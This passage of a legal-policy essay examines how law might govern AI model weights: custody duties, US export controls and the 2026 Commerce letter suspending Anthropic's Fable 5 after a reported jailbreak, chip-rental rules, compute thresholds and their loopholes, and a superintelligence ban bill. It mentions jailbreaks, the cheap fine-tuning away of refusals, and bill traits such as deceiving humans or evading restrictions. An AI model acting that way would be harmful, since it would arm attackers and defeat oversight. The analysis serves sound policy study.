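Negligence law could supply such a duty without treating the file as property. In *Johnson*, the judge compared the employer's position to leaving social security numbers in an unlocked box on the pavement, and accepted that employers can owe their staff a duty to protect such data. The duty was owed to the people the data described, whether or not they had a bailment. People harmed with a stolen model would have a harder case, because they would usually have no prior relationship with the host and would have to show that its poor security led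 to an attack that someone else carried out, perhaps years later with an altered copy.

Data protection statutes are a better precedent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that store personal data to protect it in proportion to the risk. The duty covers cloud hosts that store the data for someone else, and it does not depend on who owns the data or whether anyone can possess it. US medical privacy rules go further by requiring a cloud company that stores encrypted patient records for a hospital to help protect them even if it has no key. Legislators imposed these duties even though personal data is as easy to copy as weights are.

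A statute on weights could take the same approach by defining a holder as anyone who has a complete copy on equipment they control and knows, or has cause to suspect, what it is. The statute could let a regulator enforce the duty before a theft, so protection would not depend on the developer suing its host. Unlike bailment, it would also apply to a developer that kept its weights on its own machines.

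## Export controls, from moving weights to giving remote access

A duty on holders would leave out anyone who only uses a model over a network, like the hospital in the earlier example. But a foreign intelligence agency that wants to find flaws in another country's software needs only a model's answers, which it can get without the weights. US export officials have faced a similar problem since at least 2009, when they decided that letting foreigners use American computers remotely was not the same as sending them the computers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite view about access to two of Anthropic's AI models, and in November it restricted the renting of AI chips to Chinese companies.

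### Items, events and licences

The Export Administration Regulations apply to goods, software and "technology", which broadly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items and gives each type an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the ECCN, the destination and sometimes who will use the item and for what.

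Export controls require a licence only for certain events. If a developer in California copies its model weights to a company's data centre in Ireland, that is an export. If that company then sends a copy to Brazil, that is a re-export, and if it passes one to another company in Ireland, that is an in-country transfer.

A fourth event, called a deemed export, can happen without anything crossing a border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that if the developer releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in its California office, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. With a few exceptions, a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States.

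Export controls apply to transfers, so holding an item does not trigger the duty. A company needs a licence before it takes delivery of enriched uranium, but it can keep controlled technology in a US office for decades, or give it to another American company, without asking the Commerce Department. A bank that takes over a bankrupt developer's servers would have no duty under export law until it sent the weights abroad or let a foreign employee copy them. Companies with controlled technology still have a reason to limit who can open the files, because a careless folder setting could lead to a deemed export. This leads to some of the same precautions as a custody duty, but only against foreigners.

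The regulations do not cover published software and technology. Once a developer has published its weights for anyone to download, other people can send them abroad without a licence.

### The one entry for model weights

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It set worldwide licensing rules for AI chips and created ECCN 4E091, the only entry BIS has written for model weights. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. Exporting them would have required a licence, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless the applicant gave a convincing reason for approval. An exception would have made transfers easier for certain companies from the United States and close allies.

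The entry covered weights based on the compute used to train the model, but the duty applied only when those weights were transferred. A developer that trained a model far above the threshold had no duty under the entry as long as the weights stayed on its own domestic servers. It could also sell access to customers abroad without triggering the duty, since answering their queries does not transfer the weights.

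In May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commentators often date the repeal to the May 2025 announcement instead.

US export law therefore no longer has a category for model weights. BIS can still restrict an item for other reasons, such as a risk that a foreign military will use it, and relied partly on that power against Anthropic.

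### Remote use without a download

In a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS concluded that providing computing power for customers to use remotely was not subject to the regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, BIS took a similar position on software. A company could host a program on a US server and let people abroad use it without exporting anything, as long as they could not download the program and the company did not give them code, a licence key or controlled technology.

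Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) counts three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies had widely relied on them, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

If an architect in Madrid uses a design program on a server in Texas, the architect gets drawings back but the program stays in Texas, so the company that runs it has exported no software. A language model can be used in much the same way, so an American host could run one for a hospital in Madrid without exporting the weights.

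The same reasoning left a large gap in the controls on chips. A Chinese company that could not import an advanced American chip could rent time on one in another country. The owner kept the chip, and BIS did not regard the rental as an export to China.

### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had added safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter about both models from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main requirement, a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement also covered deemed exports. Lutnick warned of criminal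 and civil penalties for non-compliance.

This was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for something the published rules might otherwise allow. BIS can send one without asking for public comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received some in 2025. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering nearly every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

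Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report in Dawn, 2026). The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get an item. But the letter covered citizens of every country, so even a Japanese hospital would have needed a licence. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

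HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the acts the letter covered, including sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. Even Anthropic's foreign employees would have lost access without a licence, although some of them might have been needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

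Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. People usually sign up with an email address, and R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that providers do not ask for nationality. Providers can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but the user can easily disguise it, and location does not establish nationality, since a Canadian may live in Chicago. Anthropic therefore turned off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

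### The dispute over the evidence

Lutnick's letter did not explain why officials had acted. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks claimed that the technique could give users something like a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

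Anthropic disagreed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to the statement, a demonstration had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

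In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision came from the government's evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. He said a centre in another part of Commerce does that kind of testing. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

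The public evidence makes it hard to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play it down. The administration was in a separate dispute with the company over military uses of its models, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A published test comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 on the same code would have helped outsiders judge whether the letter was justified.

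### The withdrawals and the lawsuit

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick to justify the letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public as the 2018 act requires when the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including ones with open weights, could do the same things.

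Five days later, the US company Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington. It had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company wanted the judge to cancel the order and planned to ask for an injunction against enforcing it.

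Commerce relaxed the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes a second letter from Lutnick that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to an approved list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

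Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

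Anthropic's commitment to report malicious activity resembles a drug distributor's duty to report suspicious orders, but it came from a negotiation with officials who could shut down the company's best products, rather than from public rules that also apply to its rivals. Other developers were under similar but less direct pressure. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not take part in the government's voluntary reviews.

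No court appears to have ruled on Legion's lawsuit by early December 2026. The government could argue that the case is over because the controls no longer exist, and Legion could reply that Lutnick may bring them back. Until a court decides, nobody can be sure whether Commerce has the power to treat access to a model as an export.

### Whether access is a transfer

A developer that serves a foreign customer might be exporting the model's weights, its answers or access to the running model. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect data centres abroad and the developer's foreign employees.

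Some of a model's answers might count as technology. For example, working code for breaking into a power station could be information needed to use a controlled hacking tool. But Lutnick's letter did not name any such tool, and it covered all of the models' answers, including recipes and homework help.

The dispute over remote access depends on what "release" means. A company makes a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely being able to access technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends and receives text without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. A customer abroad has a similar argument, since the model stays in the United States and only its answers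 leave.

The table shows how the two views apply to a developer in California. In the last column, "Licence needed" applies if the developer has received a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

| Event | Under the advisory opinions | Under the June letter |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps its weights on its own servers | No export | No export |
| It gives its servers to an American bank | No export | No export |
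| It sends a copy of the weights to Ireland | Export | Licence needed |
| It lets a Canadian engineer in its office copy the weights | Probably a deemed export | Licence needed |
| A Canadian nurse at a hospital in Ohio asks the model a question | No export | Licence needed |
| A customer in Madrid asks the model a question | No export | Licence needed |

The government could reply that access lets users copy some of the model's abilities. A company can do this through distillation, which involves asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign developers, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this to its models.

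Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that it can run but that people can barely read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a release merely because distillation is possible. In any case, distillation is a reason to restrict customers who send millions of questions, but little reason to stop the nurse in Ohio.

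Treating access as a release also creates a problem for the government, because published software is outside the regulations. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to almost anyone who wanted to sign up. If using a model means receiving it, the company had already given it to the public, which looks a lot like publication. The government could answer that customers agree to terms that limit what they may do, or that software is published only if people can pass it on. The second answer is reasonable, but it depends on the difference between using a model and having it, which is also the basis of the objection to the letter.

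The government has a better argument about policy, based on the danger of diversion. In export law, diversion usually means an item goes to an approved buyer and ends up with somebody else. With a model, an agency could open an account through a front company and use it the same day. If the model can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, the agency has much of what it wants. Mayer Brown thought public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the underlying idea as treating access to an AI capability like access to controlled technical knowledge.

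This is a good reason for the law to cover some kinds of access, but it does not show that the law already does. The advisory opinions and the 2016 rule both suggest that it does not. The letter was also badly matched to the danger. It shut out allied governments and foreign engineers in California, but if the models had remained available to Americans, an American could still have asked the questions and sent the answers to Moscow.

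The strongest sign that Commerce lacked the power may be the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would amend the 2018 act to let BIS regulate remote access to items under its control. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that legislators thought BIS needed new authority. But only one chamber has voted for it, and legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

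### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The November 2026 rule treats remote access differently. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. It took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

Under the rule, companies that export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a seller cannot avoid the rule just by not asking an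 obvious question.

BIS rates chips in units of total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The rule applies above 12,000,000 units:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

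A data centre could therefore rent 750 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold, but renting 770 would exceed it. The threshold appears to apply to all such customers together, so renting 200 chips each to four Chinese companies would also exceed it.

The number of chips allowed under the threshold is much too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. At 40 percent of their top speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to carry out 10^26 operations. But they could run 47 copies at once of the one-terabyte model described earlier, which fits on 16 H100s. Like MIRI's proposed limit on clusters, which is about 50 times lower, the rule restricts training more than use.

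An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centres", meaning those connected so that they share resources and work as one. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. This would be inconvenient for training, which needs fast links between chips, but much less so for running many copies of a model, since each copy can answer questions on its own.

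The rule also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. Suppose an operator in Norway buys 2,000 H100s for European customers, and a year later wants to rent 800 of them to a company based in Shenzhen. The chips would not move, but the change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

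The operator also cannot avoid the rule by putting the chips inside a foreign product. Export rules usually ignore American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign-made machine, but this rule does not. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or risk losing access to future exports. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of some of these earlier arrangements open to challenge.

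The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that people will divert chips from those countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

The rule is easier to follow than the letter to Anthropic. A data centre that rents out 800 expensive chips signs a contract with its customer, sends it a large bill, and can look up who owns it. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of everyone who typed a question, including people using another company's product. The rule also avoids the legal dispute over access, because it still regulates the transfer of a chip, not its use from abroad. It therefore narrows the old advisory opinions without fully replacing them.

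A dishonest customer could still hide behind a shell company or rent through a reseller. Chip registration would help an inspector find the machines, but the inspector would also need the data centre's customer records to learn who was using them.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces (which let one company's software send requests to another's).

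Under the draft, a developer in Hangzhou would need permission to put a restricted model on a server in Indonesia, but not to keep the model in Hangzhou and let a customer in Jakarta use it through an app. The customer could get the same answers either way. But the server in Indonesia would hold a copy of the weights, which an employee could steal or a local court could order the operator to hand over, while with the app all the copies stay in China.

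China's draft therefore draws almost the same line as the American advisory opinions, and it conflicts with the view behind the letter to Anthropic. The line also suits Chinese developers, who could go on selling access abroad, and the ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable. The ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, but the exclusion for apps does little to prevent misuse by foreign customers. A criminal in Jakarta could use the model to write a computer virus without receiving any restricted technology.

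The treatment of open weights is less settled. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, as US law does, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. These provisions imply that a developer might need a licence before first publishing a restricted model, whereas under US law publication takes the weights outside the regulations.

The list was still a draft in early December. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

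### Control without possession

The letter to Anthropic and the rule on data centres both restrict what foreigners can do with things they never possess, but they put the duty on different companies. If Congress classified access to certain models as an export, anyone who controlled that access would have to check for foreign users. That could include companies that don't have the weights. Notion, for example, ran models on Fireworks's machines but decided which of its customers could use the features built on them. A rule on access could apply to both companies, while a rule on possession would apply only to Fireworks.

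The June letter did not go that far, because it was addressed only to Anthropic, and an "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it. A cloud host with its own copy of Fable 5 might have needed a separate letter, unless its contract let Anthropic order it to stop. A general rule would have to settle this in advance, or each company could assume that another was checking the customers.

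The November rule puts a duty on the company that has or supplies the chips, depending on whom the data centre serves. The duty applies whether the customer is training its own model or running one it downloaded for free, and the data centre does not need to know what the model can do. But the rule treats a Chinese company that designs medicines the same as one that trains military models, and leaves BIS to distinguish between them when it considers a licence application.

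Control also gives regulators a way to stop use after it has begun, which possession does not. Anthropic turned off two models worldwide within hours, but the letter could not have had this effect if Anthropic had published the weights. A duty based on control is therefore most useful while a few companies hold the weights and serve everyone else. It works much better if those companies can identify the customers they need to cut off. Anthropic could not, so it had to cut off hospitals and security researchers along with any spies.

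For large customers, the November rule offers a more practical model. A legislature could require developers to check the ownership of any company that buys more than a certain amount of access, and exempt ordinary users. That would make large-scale distillation harder, although someone determined could spread the questions over thousands of small accounts. It would do less to stop a hacking team, which might need only one account and a few hundred questions.

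Restricting access to a model also does not protect its weights from theft. During the nearly three weeks when the public could not use Fable 5, its weights were as valuable to a thief as before, and the licence requirement did not oblige anyone to guard them better.

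## The case for training compute and capability as the trigger

Custody rules and export controls deal with models that already exist. Many AI laws apply earlier, placing duties on the developer for making the model. The argument is that a model is dangerous because of what it can do, and that training mostly determines this before anyone copies the model. Suppose a developer trains a model that can help an amateur make a nerve agent, and 500 companies later receive the weights. A rule for holders would place duties on all 500 companies, most of which would know little about the model's abilities, whereas a rule for makers would place them on the developer alone, while there was still only one set of weights to test, repair or delete.

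The law then needs a way to identify capable models, and most legislatures have chosen training compute as a proxy for capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why this seemed a good choice. Researchers had discovered "scaling laws", which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall at a steady rate as developers add compute and data to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Models that make fewer of these errors tend to do better at useful work. Large training runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so officials could find out who was attempting them and keep the burden on rich companies instead of users.

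### Counting the operations

The usual estimate of training compute is a short multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those it uses for each token. The 6 is approximate. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per active weight, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per active weight.

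Suppose the one-terabyte model described earlier uses 200 billion of its trillion weights for each token, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 200 billion × 30 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

About 10,000 H100 chips could do this in three and a half months at 40 percent of their top speed.

The total is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the AI Act would presume that the model carries systemic risk. But it is 36 percent of 10^26, the figure in Executive Order 14110 and in the abandoned export entry for model weights. California's and New York's laws also use 10^26, together with a revenue test. The developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

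The size of a model's file has little to do with whether its training passes 10^25 operations. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion weights but uses only about 103 billion at a time, so its training would pass that level only after about 16 trillion tokens.

The EU's underlying legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and the European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold has them. Caputo nevertheless expects officials to rely mainly on the threshold, because they cannot examine every general-purpose model and need some way to choose which ones to examine.

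### When a modifier becomes a provider

A trigger based on making a model has to say what happens when somebody else changes it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. (The guidelines call this an indicative test, so it isn't a rigid rule.)

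For the model above, one third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company that further trained all 200 billion active weights would reach this limit after 10 trillion tokens, which few companies other than frontier developers could afford. If the company doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at one third of the 10^25 threshold instead, which the company would reach after about 2.8 trillion tokens. A developer that keeps its compute figure secret may therefore lower the limit for its customers.

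The rule is a reasonable way to decide who has in effect built a new model, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose someone removes the model's refusals by training it on 10 million tokens of harmful questions and answers. That takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or a millionth of the limit. One H100 could do that much arithmetic in roughly eight and a half hours, although the model is too large to fit on one chip. The training would make the model much more useful to criminals, but it would use far too little compute to give the person a provider's duties.

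SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of one counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill also had a category called "covered model derivative", which included unmodified and lightly altered copies. It could therefore apply rules to copies while still using training to decide which models were covered.

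### More ability from less training

A developer can often get the same abilities with less training compute than the formula implies. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated how much each of four techniques could save or add. The table applies three of their estimates to the example model, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch.

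| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Compute still needed | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion: enlarging a trained model and training it further | 20–76 percent | 8.6 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25 | Depends on the saving |
| Reuse: distilling an existing model or using it to speed up training | Up to about 10 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Running the model for longer on each question | About 100 times | 3.6 × 10^23 | No |

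These figures are rough because, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, they come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. Reuse and expansion also require an earlier model, and it is unclear how much of the compute used to train that model a regulator would count.

Fine-tuning, their fourth technique, improves a model's general performance by only about 2 percent when it uses 14.4 percent of the original compute. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent. For the example model, that threshold would be 4.5 trillion tokens, less than half what the EU's one-third rule allows. Gains on narrow tasks can be much larger. Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on mathematics, scored far better than its base model, although the extra training took less than a tenth of the original compute. A narrow gain in virology could be enough for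 someone who wants to make a pathogen.

The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. A "reasoning" model writes out long working before it answers, and a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps 10^24 in one that uses far more compute for each answer. The EU and US thresholds do not count the compute used to produce answers.

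Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that cutting training compute by a factor of 100 takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer. Because the extra computation recurs with every answer, a company with millions of customers would often do better to train the larger model. A group that needs a few hundred very good answers might not, and such groups could include people planning an attack.

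Caputo wrote when reports suggested that pretraining was giving diminishing returns. He worried that many more companies would reach the frontier by other methods, and that regulators could no longer rely on knowing the few leaders by name. His argument holds even if pretraining keeps working, because other methods also produce capable models.

### Reported figures and split training runs

The developer normally calculates its own training compute, and outsiders cannot see how many tokens it used. Chip records would give them a partial check. If a company ran 10,000 H100s for 105 days, the chips could have done at most about 9 × 10^25 operations. If it reported 9 × 10^24, it would be claiming that the chips ran at a tenth of their top speed, which ought to prompt questions. But the company could answer that it had used the chips mostly for failed experiments or for serving customers, and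 an inspector would need its internal logs to check that.

A developer could also split the training, running the example model on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, and having a subsidiary continue with the other 22 trillion. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used in training, so in the EU the two stages should count together, provided the regulator learns of both. Executive Order 14110 was less clear. Pistillo and Villalobos could not tell whether it added the compute for expanding a model to the compute for its original training.

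Separate companies are a harder case. Suppose three of them train the model further in turn, each adding 10^25 operations. The first adds 28 percent to the total so far, the second 22 percent and the third 18 percent. None passes the one-third mark, but the final model has had 6.6 × 10^25 operations of training, nearly twice the original amount. The companies need not be trying to avoid the law, since people improve open-weight models this way all the time, though usually on a much smaller scale.

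### Thresholds that age

As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models below a fixed compute threshold. MIRI cites a rate at which the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 1.2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after. Within two years, developers could make an equally dangerous model without reaching the EU threshold.

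The threshold also covers more models as companies spend more on training. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found around 20 models that appeared to be above 10^25 operations and none known to be above 10^26. A threshold that once covered only the most advanced models can end up covering fairly ordinary products and missing new models that are trained more efficiently.

Legislators have tried to allow for this. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without new legislation, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the bill's threshold from 2027. An earlier draft of SB 1047 covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That version would have kept pace with better algorithms, but it would also have required somebody to measure performance, which counting compute was supposed to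 avoid.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these objections and reply that thresholds only have to identify which models deserve a closer look. Pistillo and Villalobos want to repair thresholds, which they call a simple and clean but imprecise way to sort models. Ansari is more critical and thinks thresholds cannot serve as a whole system of regulation, but still considers them a useful pre-screen.

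The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill, would use compute to decide which developers must take part in a testing programme, and would use the tests to identify dangerous systems. Its threshold for an "advanced" system is 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would run the programme, which would include attacks that match sophisticated jailbreaks, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

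A filter has to be more accurate when it triggers heavier duties. If a developer above the threshold only has to send a notice and run some standard tests, including a harmless model by mistake does little harm, and the legislature can set the number low. If the developer has to guard the weights against foreign intelligence agencies, the same mistake could ruin a small company. The EU attaches its full set of systemic-risk duties to the presumption. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but the EU still relies on the number more heavily than it would if the threshold were only a filter.

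The reply is weaker for models that the filter misses. A distilled version of the example model, trained with 3.6 × 10^24 operations, would fall below the threshold and so would never undergo the test that might show it was dangerous. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover it, along with many harmless models, but would still miss models whose abilities come mainly from computation at run time.

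### Capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks

A law could also use a model's abilities directly as the trigger. Leading AI companies already have rules like this for themselves. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, sets two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and the company must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At "Critical", the company must have them during development too. These requirements apply whether the model took 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train.

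Applying such thresholds takes a lot of judgement. Anthropic has one for AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026 it told investors that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Days earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published an estimate of the company's progress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR thought Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's contribution to the research.

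A company that acts on its expectations can prepare before a dangerous model arrives, which is sensible for a voluntary policy. This approach would be harder to write into a statute, because a regulator could hardly fine a company for failing to expect something unless the law also specified what evidence should have led the company to expect it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious attempt to regulate AI by capability is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Congress has not passed it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass. The bill defines three overlapping groups of AI systems, two by capability and one by compute.

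| Group | Definition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| Systems with a "precursor" trait | Show any one of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying them |
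| Advanced AI | Trained on 10^25 or more operations | Pause until a new federal department has staff and rules |

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) attributes the definition of advanced AI to the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The pause would cover the example model, at 3.6 × 10^25 operations, though the model would be well below the threshold in the Senate's testing bill. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

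The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed in three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. According to Stan, the bill introduced on 23 September covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks. A model that only matches a competent accountant, translator and programmer could fit the outline but not the later wording. The outline also doesn't specify which humans a model should be compared with. A model might easily outperform the average adult at law, medicine and mathematics but do worse than the best specialist in each.

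The precursor traits would probably matter more in practice, because a system needs only one. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

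This bill also has a possession trigger, which Executive Order 14110 lacked for weights. It defines the prohibited system by its traits, and possessing such a system is enough to break the law. A cloud host with a copy would be covered, and the bank holding a bankrupt developer's servers might be too. Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A bank that ignored obvious signs of what was on the disks could therefore face them. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

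### Whether the definitions cover existing models

Reason's main criticism is that the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. Its best evidence is the press release in which the sponsors claimed that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities. It covers systems that automate research as well as those that "greatly" accelerate it, so the first group would be covered even though people might argue about whether doubling the pace of progress counts as "greatly".

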